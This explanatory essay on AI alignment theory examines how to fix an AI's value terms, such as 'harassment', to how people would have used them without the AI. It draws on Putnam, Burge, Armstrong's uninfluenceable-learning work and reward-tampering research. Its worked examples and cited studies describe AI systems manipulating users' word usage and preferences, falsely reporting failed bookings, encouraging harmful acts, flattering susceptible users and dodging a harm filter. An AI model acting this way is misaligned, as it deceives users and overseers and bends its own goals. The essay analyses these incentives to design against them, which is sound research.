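# Fixing the meaning of an AI's value terms by how people would have used them without the AI

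## Why an AI whose goals use human words can gain by changing those words

A value term is a word in an AI system's goal, such as "fairness" or "harassment", whose meaning depends on how people use it. Designers use such words because nobody has a complete definition of fairness to give the system, though most people can judge whether a particular case is fair. But people change how they use words, and an AI that talks with many people can influence those changes. If a narrower sense of "harassment" would make the goal easier to reach, the AI gains by getting people to adopt that sense.

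Two kinds of design aim to remove the AI's gain from changing what a value term means. One fixes the term's meaning by how people would have used it if the AI had not acted. The other lets the meaning change but adjusts the AI's score so that it gains nothing from the change. Both come from theoretical work on systems that learn their goals while pursuing them, and both draw on the older philosophical question of what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.

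In decision theory, a utility function assigns each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy is a rule that settles what the AI does in every situation it might meet. The expected value of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An idealised AI follows the policy with the highest expected value, though real systems do so only roughly.

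### What a word refers to

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in every detail except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". They would still have been talking about different liquids, because each was referring to the liquid on their own planet.

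What a person's words refer to also depends on other speakers. In the earlier *Meaning and reference* (1973), Putnam described a division of linguistic labour, in which every community has words that most people use without knowing how to test whether the words apply. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by saying "elm", because other people can tell.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, took the social part further. He describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor corrects him, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then supposes that the same man has lived the same life, with the same aches and the same words heard at the same moments, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments too. Although the two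 cases differ only in how other people use the word, Burge concludes that the man in the second case has no beliefs about arthritis, because his word means something else.

If a designer stipulates that human usage settles what "harassment" means in an AI's goal, the word's meaning there depends on human usage, whatever is true of language in general. The designer therefore doesn't need to resolve the dispute over externalism, the view that the meanings of words like this depend on the speaker's surroundings. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), slightly overstates the agreement when she says "We're all externalists now". McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* argues that Burge's examples do not support the general claim that every such word depends on the speaker's surroundings.

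The two arguments differ in a way that matters for design. Persuading people can't change the chemistry of water, so a word whose reference depends on chemistry is fairly safe from an AI that wants it to mean something else. In Burge's argument, the meaning of a word such as "harassment" depends on how people use it, and an AI could persuade them to use it differently. Externalism also leaves open whose usage counts, and at what date. The rule that settles this for a particular AI is the anchor of the value term, and choosing it is most of the design problem.

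### Why designers leave the definition to usage

The obvious alternative is to write the definition down at launch. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how that usually goes. The designer begins with a simple scoring rule that seems close to what the user wants. In testing, the system finds an easy way to score well that nobody intended. The designer adds a condition, and the process repeats. Because of this experience, researchers have turned to letting systems learn the scoring rule from people.

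Defining "harassment" by how people use the word has clear advantages over listing forbidden phrases. A list catches friends who insult each other for fun and misses a threat in polite language. It also doesn't cover forms of abuse that appear after launch. People extend the word to new cases as they meet them, and a goal defined by their usage covers those cases without being rewritten.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that if an AI learns its goal while pursuing it, it can optimise the human answers it learns from. It can do better either by serving its current goal or by steering people towards answers that give it an easier one.

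### The moderation example

In an example with illustrative figures, a platform runs an AI whose goal is to reduce "harassment", and scores it by what the word means at the end of the period. At launch, people use the word for pile-ons and repeated unwanted messages as well as threats. If the AI does nothing to affect usage, the word has a 0.8 probability of keeping this broad meaning and a 0.2 probability of narrowing to direct threats.

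The AI can attain a value of at most 4 under the broad meaning and 10 under the narrow one, because threats are fairly rare and easy to recognise, while nobody can suppress every pile-on without removing a good deal of ordinary argument. The AI can campaign for the narrow meaning through its explanations to users and the examples it highlights. The campaign subtracts 1 from the value the AI attains and raises the probability of the narrow meaning to 0.9.

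| Policy | Chance of broad meaning | Chance of narrow meaning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Campaign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.4 |

The AI campaigns, and gains 3.2. The targets of pile-ons gain nothing: the abuse continues, and people have stopped calling it harassment.

The AI gains from campaigning whenever the shift in probability, multiplied by the difference in value between the two meanings, exceeds the value it gives up to run the campaign. Here the product is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and the AI gives up 1. It would still campaign if it had to give up 4, or if it gave up 1 but could shift the probability by only 17 percentage points. So the AI doesn't need great powers of persuasion. It doesn't need to lie either, since the campaign might consist entirely of arguments that users find reasonable.

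Comparing 4 with 10 assumes that scores under the two meanings lie on a single scale, which a designer has to choose. A different choice could shrink the gain or reverse it. If the gain were reversed, the AI would campaign to keep the word broad.

Armstrong and colleagues give a case with the same structure and more extreme numbers. A child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. By the standards of either career, the penalty only lowers the reward, but the child accepts it to get the easier goal.

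### What trained models do

These examples assume an agent that calculates what it would gain. A trained language model may never make this calculation but can still learn to act as if it had, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raised the score.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. They wrote four kinds of conversation (therapy, booking a ticket, advice on a risky action, and political questions) and generated about 128,000 different openings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They trained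 the model on both groups, then repeated the process with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, where the booking tool always failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to identify them by cues in their descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. In a further test, both kinds of user had identical openings, so the model had to find out during the conversation which kind it faced. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

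Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

The conversations about risky actions are the most relevant to the moderation example. In these, a simulated user was undecided about a harmful action and then either took it or didn't. The experimenters gave users who took it a good experience, a design they concede is unrealistic, and those users rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to act. It raised its score by changing the state of the person who scored it, as the moderation AI does with its campaign.

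The parallel has limits. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" because the model exploited flaws in the users' ratings without lastingly changing their values. A shift in what a whole community means by a word would be larger and slower than any effect they measured.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, usually from a low base. For example, one model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's fell. El and Zou also showed real people sales texts written before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The effect is modest, but it shows that a skill learned on simulated people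 can carry over to real ones.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how a model changes when it is trained without any sign of which users want flattery. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated users and varied only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts describing quarrels, for which other readers had already judged who was at fault. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in training led the model to clear at-fault posters 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Training without such users left that rate unchanged. Posters who asked for honesty got almost the same extra leniency as those who did not. When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the targeting that Williams and colleagues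 had found mostly returned.

This result is close to a change in word meaning, since the model's own threshold for calling someone "in the wrong" moved. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether people who read such verdicts come to use the phrase more leniently themselves. The moderation example rests on the assumption that a model's usage changes the public's.

A theoretical result suggests that the incentive grows once an AI can change what people value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally values his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he values each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, its best policy over any period of more than two steps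 is to convert him.

### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the possible anchors with an example in which someone writes the AI's goal on paper and puts it in an envelope.

Suppose an AI is told to maximise the goal that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The AI may have to work out what the goal was, but it cannot change which goal that was. Armstrong and colleagues call a way of learning goals uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on facts the AI cannot change, as it does here. For a value term, the equivalent of the envelope is how people used the term when the AI was launched.

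Suppose instead that the goal is whatever will be in the envelope in an hour. The AI can then write the note itself, and will choose something easy. The moderation AI is in the same position, except that it has to persuade the public to write the note.

The remaining instruction is to maximise the goal that somebody would have put in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. This goal is uninfluenceable again. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what somebody would have written without the AI. Unlike the note from an hour ago, this one gives people an hour to reconsider.

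An anchor of this last kind is called a counterfactual anchor. It refers to the no-AI usage, which is how people would have used the words if the AI had not acted. A moderation AI with such an anchor would still lose 1 by running its campaign but would gain nothing, because the campaign changes only what people actually say.

The compensating designs leave the word's meaning open. People can change it, even under the AI's influence, and the AI then adopts the new meaning. When the meaning changes, the AI's utility is adjusted up or down to cancel whatever it would have gained or lost, so it has no reason to prefer one meaning over another.

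## Defining a value term by what people would have said

To use a counterfactual anchor, a designer has to turn "how people would have used the word without the AI" into a quantity that the AI can calculate. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way of doing this, called the policy counterfactual. The paper comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions score well. The score is called a reward, and a reward function does the same job as a utility function.

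Armstrong and O'Rourke start from an AI whose reward depends on an event the AI can influence. In the moderation example, the event is that "harassment" has come to mean only direct threats by the end of the period.

### The policy counterfactual

The calculation needs a world model, which lists the states the world might start in, how likely each one is, and how likely a given action is to move the world from one state to another. The AI can't see the state directly and has only its history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. The designer also supplies a default policy, the behaviour the AI imagines having followed instead of its actual behaviour. For the moderation AI, suppose for now that the default policy is not to campaign.

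The AI first uses its history to estimate which state the world started in. For each possible starting state, it then works out how likely the event would have been if it had followed the default policy from the beginning. Finally, it averages these figures, giving more weight to the likelier starting states:

P(Y | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀)

Here X is the event and Y is the counterfactual event "X would have happened under the default policy". The symbol h stands for the history, s for a possible starting state, and π₀ for the default policy. The sign Σₛ means that the AI adds up the results for all starting states.

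Suppose the moderation AI's platform could have started in either of two states. In one, users are attached to the broad meaning of "harassment", and without a campaign its meaning would narrow with probability 0.1. In the other, they are less attached to it, and the probability is 0.5. If the AI gives the first state a probability of 0.75, then the probability that the no-AI usage is narrow is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, as in the original example. If the AI then surveys users and concludes that the two states are equally likely, that probability rises to 0.3.

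The AI's reward is a weighted average of two scores, with weight P(Y | h) on the score under the narrow meaning and 1 − P(Y | h) on the score under the broad meaning. People's actual usage at the end of the period affects these weights only if it gives the AI evidence about the starting state.

### Why the AI's own policy drops out

The formula has two parts, and the AI's policy appears in neither. The only policy in P(X | s, π₀) is the default one. P(s | h) depends on the AI's actions, which are part of its history, but not on the policy that led to them. The AI chose each action based on what it had seen up to then, so the probability of that choice was the same whichever state the world had started in. That probability therefore cancels out when the AI compares the states using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Only the world's responses to the AI's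 actions help it distinguish between starting states.

The AI can still choose actions that teach it more about the starting state, but it can't choose what it will learn. In the survey example, if the AI expects its estimate to rise from 0.2 to 0.3 half the time, it must expect the estimate to fall to 0.1 the other half, so that the average stays at 0.2. No survey, campaign or other action can raise the average. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable when its expected probability is the same under every policy, and prove that Y is unriggable whatever the default policy.

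### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot that works at a concert. At the door, it can give an attendee a wristband reading "18 and over", refuse one, or ask for ID. Later, it serves drinks at the bar. Half of the attendees are adults, and each attendee has a two-thirds chance of looking their true age group. After 1% of the decisions the robot makes without asking for ID, a human checks the attendee's ID and corrects any mistake. The robot loses 1 point for each mistake the human finds and 1 point each time it asks for ID. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

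Each part of this reward works well alone. With only the door penalties, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults. With only the bar reward, it serves people who have wristbands. With both, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, it is wrong a third of the time and a human catches 1% of those mistakes, so it loses 1/300 on average. Half of the attendees get wristbands, which brings in 1/2 at the bar, for a total of 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it with 1 attendee in 200. It loses 1 for that attendee and gains 1 for each of the other 199, for an average of 99/100.

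To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the event "the attendee has a wristband" with "the attendee would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID". Under that default policy, every adult gets a wristband and no minor does, so P(Y | h) is the probability that the attendee is an adult, given what the robot has seen. A wristband that the robot handed out itself is no evidence of the attendee's age, so the robot gains nothing at the bar by handing out more of them. On the same figures, giving wristbands only to people who look like adults now earns 50/300, while giving them to everyone earns 49/300, so the robot returns to the first policy.

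The default policy in this example would score poorly if the robot followed it, averaging −1 per attendee because asking for ID subtracts 1 every time. But the robot only has to calculate what would have happened under that policy, so a designer can choose a default policy for the quality of the answers it would produce and ignore how it would score.

The robot also keeps serving minors. A third of the people who look like adults are under 18, and the robot serves nearly all of them because asking for ID would reduce its reward more than the mistakes do. The counterfactual reward removes the robot's motive to mislabel people but doesn't make it better at judging age.

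### Extending the method to any learning rule

The policy counterfactual deals with one event and two reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues extend it to any rule by which an AI learns its reward function from its history. They replace the starting state with what they call an environment, which is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the AI might do. For each environment μ, the probability of a reward function R is:

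P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

In this formula, π is the default policy, h is a complete history, and P(R | h) is the original learning rule. The AI works out which reward functions the rule would have selected if the default policy had been run in a given environment. It then averages over the environments consistent with its evidence. The result is uninfluenceable because it depends only on which environment the AI is in.

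Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property than being unriggable, as an example from the same paper shows. A coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and the AI's goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the AI can swap the goals so that it will aim for its opponent to win. The goal "white wins" has a probability of one half whether or not the AI swaps, so the goal is unriggable. The AI swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A moderation AI could similarly leave the overall chance of a narrow meaning at 0.2 but arrange for the word's meaning to narrow whenever pile-ons were common. An uninfluenceable goal rules this out, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the policy counterfactual is uninfluenceable as well as unriggable.

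Armstrong and colleagues tested the general method on a 4 by 3 grid, based on their example of the child who asks a parent about a career. The AI can collect money, worth 10 if its goal is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal is medicine. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one step from the start, and the mother is two steps away in the direction opposite the father. Each step costs 0.1. A standard AI adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it counts both goals equally. The counterfactual AI has a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever the mother would say.

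The researchers trained both AIs by Q-learning, a common method in which a system improves its estimates of what each action is worth in each situation. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The table gives the reward of the best policy each AI learned, judged by the goal the mother would name.

| What the AI knows at the start | Standard AI | Counterfactual AI |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
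| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer: 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard AI already knows what the mother will say. It still goes to ask her, because its rule gives it the banking goal only if she actually answers. In the second, it knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it avoids both and takes the money. It scores this at 4.9, because it still counts banking as half of its goal. A moderation AI would do the same if it stopped consulting users because it expected them to confirm the broad meaning.

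In a fourth set-up, where the parents always agree, both AIs ask the father and earn 5.2. The counterfactual construction changes nothing there because the original learning rule was already uninfluenceable.

The comparison is limited because Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, which made the counterfactual AI's goal correct by definition. The result in the third case depends entirely on this choice. If the father's answer had been correct, the standard AI would have earned 5.2 and the counterfactual AI 2.25. The first two cases depend on it less, because the standard AI's detour in the first wastes 0.4 under either goal, and the parents agree in the second. The experiment shows how an AI behaves once it has a default policy, but it gives no evidence that asking the mother was a good default policy.

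### Learning what the reward would have been

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to an AI whose reward function people update while it works. The moderation AI is in a similar position.

In their example, also set in a grid, a user wants the AI to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the AI visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The AI can also step on squares that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary AI sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A counterfactual AI whose default policy is to go to the user and stay there predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function, so it collects only diamonds. A default policy of doing nothing would have been a mistake, because nobody would have corrected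 the reward function and the AI would have collected rocks.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the design with a diagram that contains two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the default policy. The AI's reward depends on the actual state of the world and the reward function from the imagined copy. The AI may still tamper with the actual reward function, but its reward no longer depends on that function. The researchers conclude that the AI's only remaining motive for influencing the actual reward function is to make it a better source of information about the imagined one.

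This conclusion requires three assumptions. The actual reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world, and it must carry no information about how the world will develop. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world and the reward function used to score it.

The first assumption fails for words in public use. If people stop calling pile-ons harassment, some may feel freer to join in. A moderation AI that still has to reduce pile-ons would then have a reason to promote the broad meaning of "harassment", which includes pile-ons, or an even broader one, because that would change how people behave. The counterfactual anchor prevents the AI from making its goal easier by redefining the word, but the AI could still use the word to influence people for the sake of the goal.

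The AI also has to estimate what the reward function would have been. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if the reward function results from stable causal processes that the AI can learn about, and if those processes work the same way in the actual and imagined worlds. For a value term, this means people must pick up and pass on new meanings in much the same way whether or not an AI takes part in the conversation.

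If this condition holds, the counterfactual design has an advantage over trying to learn people's true intentions directly. Nobody ever observes those intentions, so a designer has to specify in advance how they relate to what people say. An AI can instead learn from the changes it observes in the actual reward function. The advantage is smaller in the algorithm that Everitt and colleagues sketch, because a designer would still have to supply initial probabilities for different possible intentions and a model of how people's updates depend on them. They warn that the method can require a lot of computation and that the AI may ignore a real update that nobody would have made under the default policy.

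### The moderation example with a counterfactual anchor

The no-AI usage of "harassment" is narrow with probability 0.2, whether the AI campaigns or follows its default policy of not campaigning. The values of the two meanings and the cost of the campaign are as before.

| Policy | Meaning set by actual usage | Meaning set by no-AI usage |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 5.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
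| Campaign | 8.4 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 4.2 |

The loss from campaigning doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. Even if it could make the narrow meaning certain, it would still lose 1 by doing so.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system's success in satisfying people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respected those people or shaped what they wanted. The paper is about preferences in general, but the same problem arises for words. If an AI campaigned to change how people use the word "harassment", users might afterwards sincerely agree that it had nearly eliminated harassment. A designer can detect the problem only by comparing the users' judgement with one that the AI did not influence, which the no-AI usage is meant to provide.

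Another paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), criticises alignment methods that target a fixed set of values. A counterfactual anchor partly avoids this criticism. The word has a 20% chance of narrowing without the AI's help, in which case the AI adopts the narrow meaning.

The figure of 5.2 assumes that the AI discovers what the word would have meant in time to act on it. Suppose the best it can do without knowing is to work towards the broad meaning, which yields 4 if the no-AI usage is broad and 6 if it is narrow. Its expected value is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Finding out is therefore worth 0.8 to the AI, and it will give up any smaller amount of value to do so. A survey of users would be harmless, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI with this motive might interrogate people by force. The anchor prevents the AI from gaining by changing the answer,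 but it doesn't limit how the AI looks for it.

### Side effects on the word

An AI may change a word's meaning by accident, even if it gains nothing by doing so. The moderation AI explains thousands of decisions to users, and if its explanations mostly mention threats, users may come to think that harassment means threats. The AI loses nothing when this happens, so it has no incentive to prevent it.

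A related design has the same weakness. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an agent that can take a short path to its goal if it first pushes a person off the path into a river. The researchers changed the agent's objective so that it evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path. The agent then has no reason to push and takes the long way round. But in one version of the training, the agent sometimes tried random actions and occasionally pushed the person in by accident.

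To protect the word itself, a designer would have to penalise changes in usage directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) does this for users' preferences. It estimates how preferences would shift under random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender, and penalises systems that cause different shifts. The penalty also falls on some harmless systems, because random recommendations don't produce every acceptable change. A moderation AI under such a penalty might avoid explaining its decisions at all.

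### Errors in the world model

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI has a correct world model. They add that the designer should use the AI's own model to calculate the counterfactual even if that model is wrong. An AI that uses its own model expects no gain from changing the word, even if its estimate of how people would have used it without the AI is very inaccurate.

The AI can again gain from its campaign if a separate system estimates the no-AI usage. Suppose that system mistakes the campaign's effects for a natural change in the language and raises its estimated probability that the no-AI usage is narrow. The AI can then gain by misleading the system, without having to redefine the word. The campaign reduces the value the AI obtains by 1, and the two meanings differ in value by 6, so the AI comes out ahead if it can raise the estimate from 0.2 to more than about 0.37.

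Chance events cause a different problem, because the policy counterfactual takes account of evidence only through the starting state. Suppose a court ruling halfway through the period narrows the word and would have done so whatever the AI did. If the world model treats the ruling as a coin toss after launch, the ruling provides no evidence about the starting state, and the AI will go on giving the narrow meaning a probability of 0.2. A designer can avoid this by treating the result of the toss as a hidden fact settled at the start. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) proves that every world model has an equivalent in which nothing after the start is random.

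But several such models can fit the same evidence. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) points out that models can give the same probabilities for the results of every action and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case. In the moderation example, the word narrows with probability 0.2 without the campaign and 0.9 with it. Suppose the AI campaigned and the word stayed broad anyway. The two probabilities are then compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the word would have narrowed without the campaign. Intuitively, it would have stayed broad without the campaign too, but users might have narrowed it by themselves and resisted only because the AI was pushing them.

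This uncertainty doesn't restore the motive to campaign, since each of these models still gives an average of 0.2 over all outcomes. But the choice of model can determine which meaning the AI pursues in a particular case. No amount of data on how often the word narrows will show which model is right, so the designer has to add an assumption about how people respond to persuasion.

### Defining "people" and "usage"

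The formulas assume that the AI can recognise the event X when imagining it. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this is a large assumption. For example, if an AI learns its goal by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". They connect this to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a machine come to stand for things in the world, and leave it unsolved.

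The designer of the moderation AI has to define "people" and "usage". "People" might mean the platform's users, everyone who speaks the language, or only those who have been targets of abuse. "Usage" might mean what people write in posts, what they report to moderators, or how they answer when asked whether a given case is harassment. These measures can give different results even when no AI is involved. The designer also has to fix the definitions in advance. If the meaning of "people" depended on actual usage, the AI could try to change how that word is used instead of how "harassment" is used.

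Some words will depend on these choices more than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *uninfluenceable agents* argued that people's values about the long-term future don't exist when the AI starts, because people form them by reflecting over time. The post's author replied that simpler values come out the same in many imagined versions of events, while more ambitious ones depend heavily on the details. Value terms probably differ in the same way. People would call a death threat harassment in almost any imagined world without the AI, but whether they would say the same of fifty rude replies to a politician could depend on events nobody can now reconstruct.

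## Specifying what it means that the AI did not act

The policy counterfactual needs a default policy, which for the moderation AI has so far been "not campaigning". That is too vague to program, and an AI that doesn't campaign can still shift the meaning of "harassment" through its explanations. To exclude that influence as well, the designer has to describe a world in which the AI did nothing.

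"The AI did not act" could mean at least four things. It could mean that nobody built the AI, or that somebody built it but nobody switched it on. It could also mean that the AI ran but sent only null outputs, such as blank messages, or that it produced answers but a random physical event stopped them from reaching anyone. People would notice different things in each case, and what they noticed could change how they used the value term.

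### What people would notice

If nobody built the AI, neither its decisions nor the publicity around its launch can affect how people use "harassment". This version excludes the AI's influence most completely, but it doesn't specify how the platform would have dealt with abuse instead. The platform might have hired human moderators, who write their own explanations, or left users to block one another, and the meaning of "harassment" might have developed differently in each case. The reason nobody built the AI also matters. If the most likely reason is that few users were complaining, the AI will predict usage on a platform where people had less cause to talk about harassment.

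A world in which nobody switched the AI on has the same history as the actual one up to the launch, so the AI can use everything it knows about that period. But people in that world would be expecting the AI to start. Engineers would investigate why it hadn't, and would usually get it working. If they couldn't, users who were promised protection from harassment might start arguing about what the platform had promised.

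Null outputs are the easiest candidate to put into the formulas, because sending them is a policy like any other. But users interpret a moderation system's silence. Someone who reports a pile-on and sees no action may conclude that the system reviewed it and decided it wasn't harassment. After thousands of such cases, people may use "harassment" only for threats, and the AI will have narrowed the word's meaning by doing nothing. The default policy could instead reply that the service is unavailable, though this would again make people ask what had gone wrong.

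A random physical event has the advantage of being unrelated to the platform. If noise in a wire blocks the AI's answers, the AI learns nothing from this about how much abuse there is or what users think of it. A designer can also make such events actually happen from time to time, which is the idea behind erasure events. But people still know that the AI exists, and they notice when its decisions stop arriving.

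These reactions can change the anchor a lot. Suppose the meaning of "harassment" would narrow with probability 0.2 if the AI's absence caused no scandal and 0.6 if it did, and that a failed launch has an even chance of causing one. If the designer defines inaction as a failed launch, the no-AI usage is narrow with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The AI still can't gain by campaigning, but the hypothetical scandal doubles the weight it gives the narrow meaning, from 0.2 to 0.4.

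### An improbable failure to start

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, needed a world without the AI for a different purpose. They wanted an AI to carry out a task without changing much else, so they gave it this utility function:

U = u − μR

Here u scores performance on the task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which the AI never successfully started, and μ is the weight on that difference.

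To define the world without the AI, the designers send its "on" signal along a wire that passes through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If the signal is interrupted, the AI stays off. If the AI does turn on, it calculates how likely various outcomes are, given that the signal failed. The designers can make failure so rare that the AI almost always starts, as long as failure remains possible, because a probability conditional on an event doesn't depend on how likely the event was.

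Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI off so that people can't see whether it is running. Any difference between the two worlds then comes from its decisions rather than its presence. This precaution can't work for a moderation AI, because users see its decisions all day.

People who saw the AI fail to start would probably question their probability estimates and then try again. To address this, the LessWrong post *Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes sending the AI's start signal through two stages. The first blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. Only the AI can tell which stage blocked the signal, and it bases its counterfactual on the second stage alone.

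If ε is one in a million, a failure at the first stage is about 10,000 times as likely as a failure at the second. People who see the AI fail to start will therefore be about 99.99% sure that the first stage failed. A one-in-a-hundred failure won't make them doubt their whole picture of the world, and it is likely enough for them to plan for it, for example by committing in advance not to try again immediately.

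That plan helps fix the meaning of a value term. Suppose the platform plans to hire moderators and give them a handbook that defines harassment as direct threats. The way people would use the word without the AI will then partly reflect the handbook, so whoever writes it has some control over the AI's goal.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest having a substitute send a message if the AI stays off. The substitute could be a person, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet. They introduced it so that a coherent message would no longer be evidence that the AI had run. On a moderated platform, a substitute would also prevent the reaction that silence would cause, but its explanations would influence how people use the word too. Replies drawn at random from those of earlier human moderators would probably do less than a chatbot to move that usage in a new direction.

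### Why an AI has trouble imagining its own inaction

Decision theory usually treats the world as a function that takes an action and returns a result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons and watches a screen but is not part of the game. But a real AI runs on hardware in the same world that it reasons about. Its own behaviour is a fact about that world, and an AI that knows enough about itself can work out in advance what it will do.

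An AI that uses conditional probabilities to predict the results of its actions has difficulty with actions it knows it won't take. The standard formula for the probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A. If a moderation AI is certain that it will send answers, the probability that it stays silent is 0, so the probability of anything given its silence is 0/0, which is undefined.

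An AI that reasons by logical proof does get an answer, but the answer may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant show this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that knows its own code. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

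Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in formal logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and the agent did not take the ten.
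3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can work this out from its own code, which means it can prove the sentence "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove this sentence can also prove S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The agent's logic contains no mistake. It avoids the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would bring it nothing, and that conclusion is true only because the agent avoids the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and thinking longer doesn't help the agent escape it.

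They also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds. This agent takes the ten, because it can easily show that each bill is worth its face value. But in a world that is harder to predict, the sensible proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about as short, and how a community will use a word is very hard to predict.

A moderation AI with a counterfactual anchor would constantly need to reason about its own inaction, even though it always acts. If it interpreted "if" as in formal logic, it could prove "if I had not acted, people would call only death threats harassment" because it did act. It could prove in the same way that people would have given "harassment" any other meaning. Its goal would then depend on which proof it found first.

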